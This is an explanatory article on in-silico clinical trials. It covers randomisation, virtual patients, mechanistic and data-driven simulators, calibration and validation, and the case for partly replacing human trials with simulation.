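# In-silico clinical trials: virtual patients and simulated clinicians as a partial substitute for randomised trials

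## What a randomised trial provides and what a simulation would replace

In an in-silico clinical trial, a computer model generates patients, applies a drug, a device or a medical AI tool to them, and computes what happens to each one. The name is modelled on *in vivo* (in a living body) and *in vitro* (in glass), and refers to the silicon in computer chips. Statisticians already simulate trials to choose sample sizes and compare designs. Researchers disagree about whether simulated results can also replace results from real people. The answer depends on what a trial in real people provides.

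### Why a trial needs a comparison group

Suppose 100 people with a chest infection take a new drug, and 70 of them are well two weeks later. That figure alone doesn't show whether the drug works, because many chest infections clear up without treatment. If 70 of the 100 would have recovered anyway, the drug achieved nothing; if 50 would have, it added 20 recoveries; if 80 would have, it did harm. A trial therefore needs a control group of people who do not get the drug, whose recoveries serve as what Lancaster University's *Clinical Trials* calls a "yardstick". The textbook chapter *Randomized controlled trials* describes a famous example, the British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis in 1946–47. The investigators randomly assigned patients to streptomycin with bed rest or to bed rest alone, which was then the standard care.

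The two groups also have to be alike. Suppose 90% of children and 60% of adults recover from the infection within two weeks, and the drug has no effect. A doctor gives it to 50 patients, 30 of them children, and compares them with 50 untreated patients, 20 of them children. On average, 39 of the treated patients and 36 of the untreated patients will recover, so the drug appears to raise the recovery rate by 6 percentage points. *Randomization and allocation, blinding and placebos*, another textbook chapter, gives a general formula for this false effect. It is the difference in the number of children between the groups, times the difference in outcome between children and adults, divided by the group size. Here that is 10 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.06.

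An investigator who knows that age matters can put equal numbers of children in each group, but this doesn't balance differences that nobody has measured or thought of, such as a gene that slows recovery. Random assignment helps balance both known and unknown differences, because a coin toss has no connection with a patient's age, genes or anything else. The international guideline on trial statistics (ICH E9), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), states that randomisation "tends to produce" groups with similar prognostic factors, "known and unknown".

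Randomisation balances the groups only on average. If 50 children and 50 adults are split at random into two groups of 50, an uneven split of the children will typically produce a false difference of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each group, the typical error falls to about 0.7 points. Statisticians can calculate the likely size of these chance errors, including those from unmeasured causes, and include it in the margin of error around a trial's result. They have no comparable calculation for the bias that arises when a doctor tends to give new drugs to younger patients.

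Randomisation makes the groups similar at the start of the trial, and blinding helps to keep them similar afterwards. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who is getting the drug. Otherwise, a doctor who believes in the drug may look after treated patients more closely, or be readier to record a patient with a lingering cough as "well". The ICH E9 guideline also lists less obvious sources of bias, including how investigators handle patients who drop out and which data they leave out of the analysis.

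### Two possible outcomes, one of them observed

Statisticians express all this with a notation called potential outcomes. Each patient $i$ has two: $Y_i(1)$, the outcome with the treatment, and $Y_i(0)$, the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference,

$$Y_i(1) - Y_i(0).$$

Nobody can ever observe it. A patient who takes the drug reveals $Y_i(1)$, and $Y_i(0)$ remains unknown for good. (Giving the drug later does not solve the problem, because by then the infection has moved on.)

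A randomised trial gets around this by giving up on individuals and estimating an average. Write $T=1$ for patients assigned to the drug and $T=0$ for the controls. Because chance alone decided who went where, the treated patients are a random sample of everyone's $Y(1)$, and the controls are a random sample of everyone's $Y(0)$. So

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

where $E$ stands for the average. Everything on the left comes from observation. The right-hand side is the treatment effect: the difference between the outcomes a group would have with the treatment and without it. The step from one to the other requires no theory of how the drug works.

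A simulator can estimate a drug's effect on an individual by running the same simulated patient twice, with and without the drug, and subtracting one outcome from the other. But both outcomes come from the model, so their difference depends on what its builders assumed about the drug or what the model learned about it from earlier data. Randomising the simulated patients cannot correct a wrong assumption about the drug, because it only balances the groups, and the patients in both would still respond according to that assumption.

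The choice of which outcome to simulate also matters. A surrogate is a measurement, such as a blood marker, that stands in for what patients care about, such as survival. The ICH E9 guideline warns that many treatments that strongly improved a proposed surrogate turned out to harm patients. Even a simulator that predicts a surrogate perfectly could therefore favour a harmful treatment.

### Phases, failures and costs

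New drugs normally go through three phases of human trials before approval. The sizes and durations in the table come from FDA's *Step 3*, an introduction to clinical research for the public. The pass rates are more recent and cover 2014 to 2023; they come from the data company Citeline, by way of Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Programmes that pass |
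|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Safety and dose | 47% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Side effects and early signs of efficacy | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug benefits patients | 55% |
| Regulatory review | – | – | Decision on approval | 92% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives a drug entering phase 1 a 6.7% chance of reaching the market. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, divided approvals by the number of drugs that entered phase 1 and got a higher average of 14.3%, with individual companies between 8% and 23%. The disease matters at least as much as the company. Chancellor (2024), writing for Citeline, reported rates from 4.5% to 19.1% across disease areas.

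Most drug failures have biological causes. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected published failure rates going back to 1963 and attributed 77% of failures to safety, efficacy or how the body handles the drug. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, and they use the figure to argue against animal testing. Their range for overall failure, roughly 80% to 91%, is if anything lower than Citeline's.

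Failures also account for much of the cost. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, which covers 2000 to 2018, put the average cost of developing one new drug at $172.7 million. Including drugs that failed raised it to $515.8 million, so two thirds of the spending before capital costs went on failures. Adding the cost of capital brought the total to $879.3 million.

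Estimates of the total cost of developing a drug vary widely with the companies and years sampled. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, found a median of $708 million for drugs approved in 2019, but a few very expensive programmes raised the mean to $1.31 billion. At the top of the range, Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives an average of $2.67 billion, including failures, across 20 of the largest drug companies in 2025, up from $2.23 billion in 2024.

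Clinical development also slowed in 2025, taking 10 years from end to end, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next grew by three months.

Some AI simulations take a month or less, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026. It puts the drug industry's yearly spending on human trials at about $140 billion. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the simulation company QuantHealth, says in the report that the aim is to run "fewer trials that are going to fail".

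Such a tool would be most useful in phase 2, where the AI now in wide use has not yet helped. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compared small companies' AI-enabled drug programmes with similar programmes that did not use AI. The AI-enabled programmes, most of which had used AI to design the molecule, passed phase 1 at a rate of 75%, well above their peers, but did no better in phase 2. The sample is small, but designing a good molecule appears to be a separate problem from predicting how patients will respond to it, which is what an in-silico trial has to do.

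### Virtual patients, digital twins and simulated clinicians

The basic unit of an in-silico trial is the virtual patient, a set of model parameters or a generated record that represents one possible patient. In a heart model, it might consist of a heart rate, a vessel diameter and a few dozen other quantities, while in a model that learns from hospital records it might look like a row in a database. A virtual population is a collection of virtual patients that together resemble a real group. Achieving that resemblance requires calibration, which means adjusting the model until its output fits observed data.

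Strictly speaking, a digital twin is a virtual patient fitted to one real person's data, but writers often use the term for almost any model-generated patient.

In a trial, doctors adjust doses and decide when to stop treatment, and radiologists judge whether a scan shows a tumour. A simulated clinician is software that makes those decisions. It matters most in tests of imaging devices and medical AI tools, where the result depends on how a clinician interprets the image or acts on the advice.

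### Yang's five levels

In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026), Jingyuan Yang of the drug company AbbVie sorts the uses of these models into levels by how much of a trial they generate. Yang treats a trial as a table with one row per patient and three blocks of columns: $X$, what the investigators record before treatment; $T$, the treatment assigned; and $Y$, the outcomes. At each level, a model trained on earlier data fills in a different part of the table.

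| Level | Observed | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic score adjustment | $X$, $T$ and $Y$ | One predicted outcome per patient, computed from $X$ |
| 2. Response trajectory prediction | $X$, $T$ and early $Y$ | The rest of $Y$ |
| 3. Virtual control | $X$, and $Y$ under treatment | $Y$ without treatment |
| 4. Synthetic population | Published summaries of a target population | Individual $X$ |
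| 5. Fully synthetic patients and responses | Nothing from the future trial | $X$ and $Y$ |

The chest-infection trial can illustrate all five levels. At level 1, the trial runs as usual, with a real control group. The model adds only a prognostic score, such as each patient's predicted chance of recovery given age and severity, which the statisticians use to make the comparison more precise.

At level 2 the trial is half finished. Patients who enrolled last week have no two-week result yet, so the model forecasts one from the data collected so far. It repeats this many times, drawing a different plausible set of missing results each time, to show the company how often the final estimate would meet its threshold for continuing. Yang insists that these forecasts are scenarios, not data, and recommends testing the model by forecasting from earlier dates for which the outcomes are now known.

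At Level 3, the model predicts how each treated patient would have fared without the drug, which is the $Y_i(0)$ that no one can observe. A company can use these virtual controls to shrink the real control group or to replace it entirely. Yang regards replacing it as much riskier, because without real controls no one can use the trial's own data to check the model's predictions.

Level 4 is for comparisons with a rival's drug when the rival has published only averages, such as a mean age of 52 and 40% smokers. The model generates individual patient profiles that fit those averages. The company then looks for similar patients in its own trial and compares their outcomes with the rival's published result, since the rival's individual outcomes remain unknown. The averages do not show whether the smokers were also the older patients, so Yang advises repeating the comparison under different assumptions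 about such correlations.

Level 5 is a full in-silico trial. One model generates patients who meet the entry criteria, and another generates their responses. The designers specify who gets which treatment, how often patients attend, how many skip doses and how many drop out. They then run the planned analysis on hundreds or thousands of simulated trials and count how often it detects a simulated effect and how often it reports an effect when none was simulated. Errors compound because the generated responses depend on the generated patients.

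Regulators have less experience with the higher levels, but Yang ties the danger to how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a mistake would be, not simply to the amount of generated data. A level 5 rehearsal that helps a company choose between two trial designs can be quite wrong and waste only money, whereas errors in a level 3 control group submitted to a regulator as proof of benefit can put an ineffective drug on the market. The same model might therefore be accurate enough for a prognostic score but not for replacing real controls.

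Yang's framework covers only models that learn from data, not those that work from equations for physiology or drug action. It also has no column for simulated clinicians, although software that reads a trial's scans in effect produces part of $Y$.

### Three positions

The most ambitious position is that in-silico trials can entirely replace some human trials. The white paper *Advancing in Silico Clinical Trials for Regulatory Adoption and Innovation* (2025) leans towards this position when it refers to "partially replacing" animal and human studies. A more cautious position, close to Yang's own advice, is that simulation should make randomised trials more precise and better planned, while the proof still comes from real patients assigned to treatments by chance. Sceptics hold that simulation cannot supply the evidence randomisation supplies, because a model can only work out the consequences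 of the knowledge and data used to build it, which do not include the effect of a new treatment.

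## How virtual patients are built and calibrated

A simulator can be mechanistic, built from equations for how the body, the drug or the device works, or data-driven, built by having software learn patterns from the records of past patients. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation of FDA guidance, adds hybrid models, which combine the two. The categories overlap, since most mechanistic models contain at least a few numbers fitted to measurements. But the difference matters for new treatments, because equations can at least be run for a dose or an implant that nobody has tried, whereas a model trained only on records has no examples of it.

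### Equations for drugs, diseases and devices

A very simple mechanistic patient consists of two numbers. Suppose a dose $D$ of an injected drug spreads evenly through a volume $V$ of fluid in the body, and the liver and kidneys clear $CL$ litres of that fluid each hour. The concentration after $t$ hours is then

$$C(t) = \frac{D}{V}\,e^{-(CL/V)\,t}.$$

With a dose of 100 mg and a volume of distribution ($V$) of 50 litres, the drug's concentration starts at 2 mg per litre. Twelve hours later it is 0.60 mg per litre in a patient whose clearance ($CL$) is 5 litres an hour, and 0.18 mg per litre in one whose clearance is 10. To make a thousand virtual patients, the modeller draws a thousand pairs of $V$ and $CL$ from distributions found in earlier studies. More detailed models replace the single volume with separate organs and the blood flowing between them, but the sampling works the same way,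 as *From Population-Based PBPK to Individualized Virtual Twins* describes.

Virtual patients of this kind are easy to generate in large numbers. *Osimertinib Optimal Dosing Through Population Pharmacokinetics in Virtual Patients with NSCLC* reports a simulation of 4,000 people taking a lung cancer drug, 1,000 from each of four published models. The large number can mislead, because the simulated patients add no information about real people beyond what the four models already contained.

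The formula above covers only what the body does to the drug. In *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials*, Craig, Gevertz and colleagues (2023) say that the drug's effects on the body are harder to model. For cancer drugs, much of the early evidence is tumour growth curves in mice, which do not predict how human tumours behave.

Quantitative systems pharmacology addresses this by modelling the disease as well as the drug. Poels, Elmeliegy and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging quantitative systems pharmacology modeling for elranatamab regimen optimization*, built such a model at Pfizer for elranatamab, the company's drug against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The drug is an antibody with two arms. One attaches to a T cell, a type of immune cell, and the other to BCMA, a protein on the cancer cell, and the T cell then kills the cancer cell.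 The model consists of differential equations for the binding, the killing, the growth of the tumour and the shedding of BCMA into the blood, where it soaks up some of the drug.

In these equations, a very high dose can kill fewer cancer cells than a lower one, because most T cells and cancer cells bind separate antibodies and fewer antibodies link the two. In the simulations, 68% of virtual patients responded to 76 mg a week and 66% to twice that dose. A data-driven model could have predicted this only if its training data included enough real patients who had taken too high a dose.

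Device models rely on physics and anatomy. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight simulated device studies. In one of them, FDA's VICTRE project, software generated about 3,000 artificial breasts, compressed them as a mammography machine would, and traced X-rays through them to produce images. Another, FD-PASS, tested a mesh tube that slows the flow of blood into an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall. Its builders started with over 300 artery models taken from patients' scans and kept the 82 that met the entry criteria. They ran each model at normal and at high blood pressure and counted these as 164 virtual patients.

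The review describes four ways to fill such a cohort. Modellers can copy real people one for one. They can alter the copies, as one group did when it gave heart failure to 24 hearts reconstructed from scans. They can also use the copies to estimate how each parameter varies, then sample new patients from those distributions. Finally, they can sample from ranges reported in published studies. This last method needs no patient data, but published studies seldom report how parameters vary together. Women, for instance, have smaller hearts on average and different cardiac electrophysiology, so a program that samples size and electrical properties separately will generate some combinations that don't occur in real people.

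### Sampling, rejecting and weighting

A systems pharmacology model may have dozens of parameters, many of which nobody can measure in a living patient. The modeller first decides which ones should differ between virtual patients. Craig and colleagues suggest fixing those on which studies agree, such as a drug's half-life, and those that barely affect the result. The modeller identifies the second group through a sensitivity analysis, changing the parameters and recording how much the output changes. In the elranatamab model, nine parameters were left to vary, most of them related to the number of receptors on the cells, the strength of tumour-cell killing and the growth of resistance.

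Poels and colleagues then drew about 10,000 random combinations of the nine, each from a range based mainly on the literature. They simulated every combination without treatment and rejected those in which the cancer grew faster or more slowly than doctors have ever observed, which left about 4,000. An optimisation algorithm picked 120 of these whose combined results resembled those of the real trials, including the levels of tumour proteins in the blood over time and the share of patients who responded. The team repeated this selection to obtain ten different virtual populations of 120.

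*Virtual clinical trials via a QSP immuno-oncology model* simulates each lung tumour growing from a few cells for 8,000 days and keeps only the patients whose tumours reach a plausible size. Rejecting implausible patients becomes wasteful when a model has many outputs to check. The blood pressure model in *Mathematical modeling of antihypertensive therapy* has 57 inputs and 54 outputs. If each output independently had a 90% chance of being plausible, only $0.9^{54}$, or about 0.3%, of the patients would pass. A program can instead adjust each rejected patient's inputs until the outputs fall within range, but this takes many extra runs per patient, which is impractical when the model is slow.

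The surviving patients are each possible, but together they may not resemble any real group. Take the chest infection from which 90% of children and 60% of adults recover. If half the surviving virtual patients are children, 75% of them will recover. If only a fifth of the patients in the real trial are children, the modeller should count each virtual child 0.4 times (0.2/0.5) and each virtual adult 1.6 times (0.8/0.5), which brings the recovery rate down to 66%. In general, the weight of a virtual patient with characteristics $x$ is

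$$w(x) = \frac{\text{share of real patients with } x}{\text{share of virtual patients with } x}.$$

Choosing 120 patients out of 4,000 is a cruder version of the same thing, with every weight either one or zero.

Weighting is harder when only summary figures are available from the real trial. *Alternate virtual populations elucidate the type I interferon signature* describes a cohort of about 1,200 virtual patients with rheumatoid arthritis. A handful of trial statistics cannot determine a separate weight for each patient, so the modellers assigned a probability distribution to each underlying biological characteristic and calculated the weights from those distributions. Weighting also fails if the cohort contains hardly any patients of the required type, because a few individuals then dominate the result. *Multiscale, mechanistic model of Rheumatoid Arthritis to enable decision making* describes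 a later model for which the modellers had to generate extra patients similar to the scarce ones before they could select a population of about 300.

Very different virtual populations can match a trial's summary figures perfectly. If a trial reports only that half its patients responded, the responders could be those with the mildest disease or those with the most severe. *Building virtual patients using simulation-based inference* describes a way to avoid some of this guesswork by fitting the model to each real patient separately and keeping several likely parameter sets for each, but individual data rarely cover more than a few hundred people. *A QSP Model for Predicting Clinical Responses* calls the choice of the most representative virtual population an open question.

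Craig and colleagues give a small example of how much can depend on these choices. They modelled a virus that kills cancer cells and fitted the model to the average tumour growth of treated mice. To create variety, they drew the growth rate, the initial tumour size and the infectivity of the virus from normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of a quarter of the mean. They rejected any tumour whose growth was more than three standard deviations from the mouse average, and continued until they had 100 virtual patients. Tumours shrank in 29% of them at ten times the dose given to the mice, but the dose had to be 87 times higher for all 100 to respond.

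Craig and colleagues found that the virus would probably need an impractically high dose, which they present as a hypothesis to test. This result is more useful than the 29% figure, which is less reliable because it depends on the assumed spread of a quarter. With no spread, either every virtual patient would respond or none would.

### Parameters that the data cannot pin down

Fitting a model to data doesn't always settle its parameters. A standard equation for the effect of a drug at concentration $C$ is

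$$\text{effect} = \frac{E_{max}\,C}{EC_{50}+C},$$

where $E_{max}$ is the largest effect the drug can have and $EC_{50}$ is the concentration that produces half of it. Suppose one modeller sets both parameters to 100 and another sets both to 50.

| Concentration | Effect if both are 100 | Effect if both are 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 48 |

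At a concentration of 1, the two versions predict almost the same effect, but at 100 one predicts an effect 50% larger than the other. This is because the effect is close to $(E_{max}/EC_{50})\,C$ when $C$ is much smaller than $EC_{50}$, so data from low doses determine only the ratio of the two parameters, which is 1 in both versions.

Collecting more data at low doses is an inefficient way to tell the versions apart. If each measurement has a typical error of 10%, it would take over 400 measurements at a concentration of 1 for the difference between the versions to reach twice the standard error. At a concentration of 100, a single measurement would almost be enough to distinguish them. But a company that wants to know whether a high dose is safe or useful may be running the simulation because it has no measurements at that dose.

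Statisticians call a parameter like this practically non-identifiable, meaning that the available data do not determine it but better data would. For other parameters, no data of the same kind would be enough. If a population of cells grows at a net rate of 2, the birth rate might be 3 and the death rate 1, or 10 and 8, and even perfect counts of the cells would not show which pair is right. The modeller then has to measure births or deaths separately, or work with the net rate alone.

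A modeller can detect the problem by fixing one parameter at a series of values and refitting all the others each time. If the fit gets clearly worse both above and below the best-fitting value, the data are sufficient to estimate the parameter. In the example, low-dose data would rule out a very small $E_{max}$, because the predicted effect would start to level off within the tested doses, but not a large one, because $EC_{50}$ can rise with it.

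The same happens with real models. Craig and colleagues show two versions of a cancer immunotherapy model that fit 31 days of tumour measurements almost equally well but give completely different predictions after day 31.

In a virtual population, this kind of uncertainty can look like real differences between patients. A modeller who builds half the virtual patients with each version of the drug equation will get an average effect of 42 at a concentration of 100, and the population will seem to contain both strong and weak responders. In reality, everyone might respond like the first group, or everyone like the second. Craig and colleagues don't think modellers should discard every model with such parameters, because a simpler model may not reproduce the real differences between people. Keeping these models is reasonable when the aim is to explore what could happen, but they give no basis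 for stating what fraction of patients will respond.

### Simulators that learn from health records

Data-driven simulators learn patterns from patient data instead of using equations for the body. Many recent ones work like the language models behind chatbots, but they repeatedly predict the next entry in a patient's record instead of the next word. An entry can be a diagnosis, a prescription, a test result or the time until the next event. The simulator adds each predicted entry to the record before predicting the next one. It draws each entry at random from the likely ones, so repeated runs for the same patient give different futures.

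*High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (Akagi, Seki and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, built from the records of the University of Tokyo Hospital. Earlier models of this type mostly left out laboratory results because the transformer, the neural network they use, was designed to choose among separate items rather than produce numbers. The Tokyo team had the model choose one of 601 percentiles, which they then converted back into a value for the relevant test. The training data covered about 341,000 patients from 2011 to the end of 2022.

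The researchers set aside the most recently registered patients for testing and used the 7,907 who were admitted in 2023. At noon on each day of a hospital stay, up to day 30, the simulator received the patient's record so far and generated 256 versions of the next seven days. The 103,579 starting points produced 26.5 million simulated timelines.

As a group, the simulated patients closely resembled the real ones. The frequencies of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests had a correlation above 0.98 with the real frequencies. For a typical laboratory test, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real results was 1.8 percentage points. However, resemblance at the group level is a fairly easy test to pass. A much cruder method, which drew timelines at random from the 2022 records and ignored the individual patient, still had a gap of only 4.0 points.

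Forecasts for individuals are harder. The predicted probability of an event is the share of a patient's 256 simulated futures that contain it. The researchers checked these predictions for eight events, including death, discharge, blood transfusion and low potassium. The total number of predicted events was close to the actual number for all eight, although the simulator predicted slightly too many abnormal test results. It also distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients better than chance, often by a wide margin. Accurate totals alone would not show this, because a model that gave every patient the average risk would also get them right. The researchers did not compare the simulator with the risk scores that hospitals already use.

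The study covers only inpatients at one hospital, and its simulations run at most a week ahead, a small fraction of the length of a phase 3 trial. It does not include vital signs such as blood pressure. The simulator generates doctors' prescriptions as well as patients' illnesses, so its virtual patients receive the care that was customary in Tokyo in 2022.

None of these tests examined the effect of a treatment. A user can add a drug to a patient's record and run the simulation, but the model has learned only what usually follows a prescription, which may differ from what the prescription causes. Patients who receive blood transfusions are often sicker than those who don't, so adding a transfusion could worsen the predicted outcome even if transfusions help. Akagi and colleagues acknowledge that use in trials may require separate methods of causal inference. The simulator also has no entry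 for a drug that the hospital has never prescribed, because its roughly 16,600 possible entries were all taken from past records or defined in advance.

TWIN-GPT and DT-GPT are instead language models first trained on ordinary text and then on patient data written out as text. Yang mentions TWIN-GPT as a step towards trials with fully simulated patients and responses. Medical knowledge from the ordinary text might help such models with treatments that are rare in the patient data. That text also makes testing harder, because it may include the published results of the trial the model is supposed to predict.

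### Hybrid models

Modellers often build hybrids because a physical model doesn't predict the clinical outcome. An engineer can calculate how far the tip of a nerve-stimulating wire will shift inside the body, but a trial would count the patients who had complications. A statistical model fitted to past patients is usually used to convert the displacement into a probability of complications. Without one, the modeller needs a substitute for the clinical outcome. The aneurysm study counted a fall of more than 35% in average blood speed as success, on the argument that the aneurysm would then probably close.

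Machine learning can also replace equations that take too long to solve. The modeller runs the full physical simulation for a limited number of patients and trains a fast approximation, called an emulator, on the results. The emulator can then simulate thousands more, but it reproduces any mistake in the original equations and may make new errors on patients unlike those in the training runs. *Two heads are better than one* describes another combination, in which machine learning helps choose or weight a mechanistic model's virtual patients.

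A hybrid model can be wrong even if most of its parts are right. In their 2024 review, Pathmanathan and colleagues say the step from physical result to clinical outcome is perhaps the hardest to check, because suitable data are scarce. They knew of no case where anyone had tested such an outcome model, or a simulated clinician, on independent data.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Before testing whether a model is realistic, its builders have to check that the computer solves the equations correctly. This check, called verification, has two parts. According to *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021), code verification means running the software on problems with known answers to find bugs, and calculation verification means estimating the error that remains because computers work in finite steps.

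The injected drug from earlier can serve as a test problem. For the patient who clears 10 litres an hour, the exact concentration after 12 hours is 0.181. A simple program that updates the concentration once an hour gives 0.137, and with half-hour steps it gives 0.160. Halving the step halved the error, as theory predicts for this method, which suggests that the code is correct and the error comes from steps that are too long.

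The right step size can differ between patients. With hourly steps, the program's result is 24% too low for this patient but only 6% too low for the one who clears 5 litres an hour. Modellers commonly check the numerical error on a single patient who seems representative. Pathmanathan and colleagues recommend checking several, including those likely to have the largest errors.

Modellers next calibrate the model, then validate it by comparing its output with real data they did not use to build it. The data must be separate because a wrong model can fit the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a modeller knows that a fifth of the patients in a chest infection trial were children and that 66% of all the patients recovered. A model with recovery rates of 90% for children and 60% for adults would reproduce the 66%, but so would one with rates of 70% and 65%. The modeller cannot tell from this trial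 which model is right, but could from a second trial that enrolled only children. For the same reason, test data no longer provide a fair test once a modeller has adjusted the model to improve its results on them.

Poels and colleagues ran such a test on the elranatamab model. Its virtual populations matched the main trial data well, but the algorithm had selected them to do so. The researchers therefore also simulated 13 patients whose results they had kept out of the calibration and who received the drug every two weeks instead of every week. Most of these patients' measurements fell within the model's 95% prediction range. The model also correctly predicted lasting improvement in patients who responded and rapid disease worsening in those who did not. This is encouraging, but 13 patients are few, and they took the same drug in one of the trials that had supplied the calibration data. The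 model did less well in other comparisons. It overestimated the concentration of free drug in the blood at first and underestimated it after day 50.

The simulations also suggested that patients who respond to weekly doses relapse less often if they then switch to a dose every two weeks. Within three years of treatment, 17.4% of simulated patients who switched had relapsed, against 22.8% of those who stayed on weekly doses. In the real trial, responses did last after the switch, but there were no data on patients who continued weekly doses, so the claimed advantage comes from the model alone.

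Validation is most convincing when it compares each virtual patient with the real person behind it. In one study in the device review, doctors paced the hearts of seven patients in two ways. The modellers fitted each virtual heart to the first set of recordings and tested it on the second. Invented patients have no real counterpart, so modellers compare the whole virtual group with a real one instead, sometimes by trying to reproduce a past trial. The virtual group is often less varied than the real one. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a virtual group with the right average but too little variety might be good enough to plan a trial, though not to replace one.

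Groups can also match by luck, when two errors cancel out. The review warns of getting the "right answer for the wrong reason" and advises modellers to test the parts of a simulation as well as the final result. How closely the test resembles the intended use also matters. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around an artificial hip. Its builders might test it on a synthetic bone in a laboratory rig, but this would reveal little about how the model performs across the range of bones, bodies and movements among real patients.

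### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

Viceconti and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty in a model's output: the assumptions behind the equations, the numerical solution and the parameter values. Modellers usually deal with uncertain parameters by repeating the whole simulated trial many times. For each run, the program draws a new set of values for the uncertain parameters, such as $E_{max}$ and $EC_{50}$, and uses that set to simulate all the patients. Differences between patients within a run represent human variation, while differences between runs represent the modeller's uncertainty about the parameters.

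With 10,000 virtual patients at a concentration of 100, one version of the drug equation gives an average effect very close to 50 and the other gives an average very close to 33. Simulating ten million patients would make each average more precise but would not bring them closer together. A narrow margin of error in a simulated trial may therefore reflect only the large number of virtual patients, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the equation is right.

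Poels and colleagues used their ten virtual populations, all of which fitted the trial data, to estimate the uncertainty in their results. This captures the uncertainty from selecting different patients, but only part of the total, because all ten populations came from the same 4,000 candidates and the same equations. If the equations misrepresent how the drug works, all ten populations will share the error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

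In a human trial, random errors in, say, a blood test add to the scatter of the outcomes and so widen the margin of error without any extra calculation. A simulated trial's margin reflects only the errors that its builders thought to include. Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparison of the two is therefore too favourable to simulation. They worry that a full account of uncertainty could make simulated trials look worse than human ones, where investigators rarely calculate how measurement errors affect the final result.

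## The case for replacing some human trials

Hardly anyone who argues for replacing human trials wants to replace all of them. Viceconti, Henney and Morley-Fletcher (2016), in *In silico clinical trials*, summarise the conclusions of Avicenna, a European Commission project that gathered the views of 577 experts. Borrowing three terms from the debate over animal experiments, they write that simulation could reduce the number of people in trials, refine trials so that participants face less risk or the results are more predictive, and partially replace trials. They specify partial replacement because all the experts ruled out complete replacement for high-risk products in the foreseeable future.

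Others go further. Frangi, Denison and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the power of computational modeling and simulation across the product lifecycle*, write that simulated trials can increasingly "fully replace" human ones, given enough data and a suitable design. They wrote for InSilicoUK, a British network that promotes the technology. Badano (2021), in *In silico imaging clinical trials*, expects simulation to become the most important evidence regulators use to judge imaging devices. Badano works at the FDA and led VICTRE, its simulated mammography trial.

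Many supporters have a commercial interest. About half of the Avicenna experts came from drug or device makers, or from providers of simulation and trial services. Frangi's co-authors include employees of the device makers Medtronic and Boston Scientific and of the simulation companies ANSYS and Dassault Systèmes, as well as academics and staff of the British medicines regulator. These interests matter most for the estimates of savings, some of which come from the companies.

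### Sparing the participants

The simplest argument for replacing human trials is that virtual patients can't be harmed. The human trial that VICTRE set out to reproduce exposed each of 400 women to X-rays from two types of machine, according to *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. Badano thinks simulation is especially attractive for newborns and infants, who are more sensitive to radiation. Frangi and colleagues warn that people who receive an experimental implant may lose support for it once the trial ends.

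The companies tend to stress the harm of giving patients placebos. Hill (2024), of the digital-twin company Aitia, writes that hardly anything in medicine seems as cruel as giving a placebo to someone who needs treatment. But a placebo deprives patients of a benefit only if the drug works, and many drugs that enter phase 3 fail there. Patients given a placebo instead of a useless drug avoid its side effects. Virtual controls would spare some patients a placebo without reducing the number who take the unproven drug.

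Replacing the whole trial with a simulation would spare its participants the risks, but the first people to use the product would then be ordinary patients. They would not have volunteered for an experiment, and doctors would probably watch them less closely than trial participants. This does no harm if the simulation is accurate, but if it is wrong, the harm falls on a larger group and may take longer to detect. Frangi and colleagues set the demanding standard that a well-informed patient should be able to accept simulated evidence as confidently as evidence from human trials.

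### People whom trials miss

Some trials are impossible because there aren't enough patients. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle bone disease. It affects about 200 of the children born in the United States each year, so nobody could run a phase 3 trial with 2,000 of these children, all of the same age.

A similar problem arises when a common treatment is dangerous only for people with a rare combination of traits. If one person in 10,000 has the combination, a typical device trial of 200 people has a 2% chance of including anyone with it. A drug trial of 3,000 has a 26% chance, and a single bad outcome would prove little. A modeller can create as many such patients as needed. Viceconti and colleagues remark that it is much easier to create a virtual patient with a body mass index above 90 than to recruit one. Modellers can also impose extreme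 conditions. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* (Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues, 2021), for example, tested each artery at high blood pressure.

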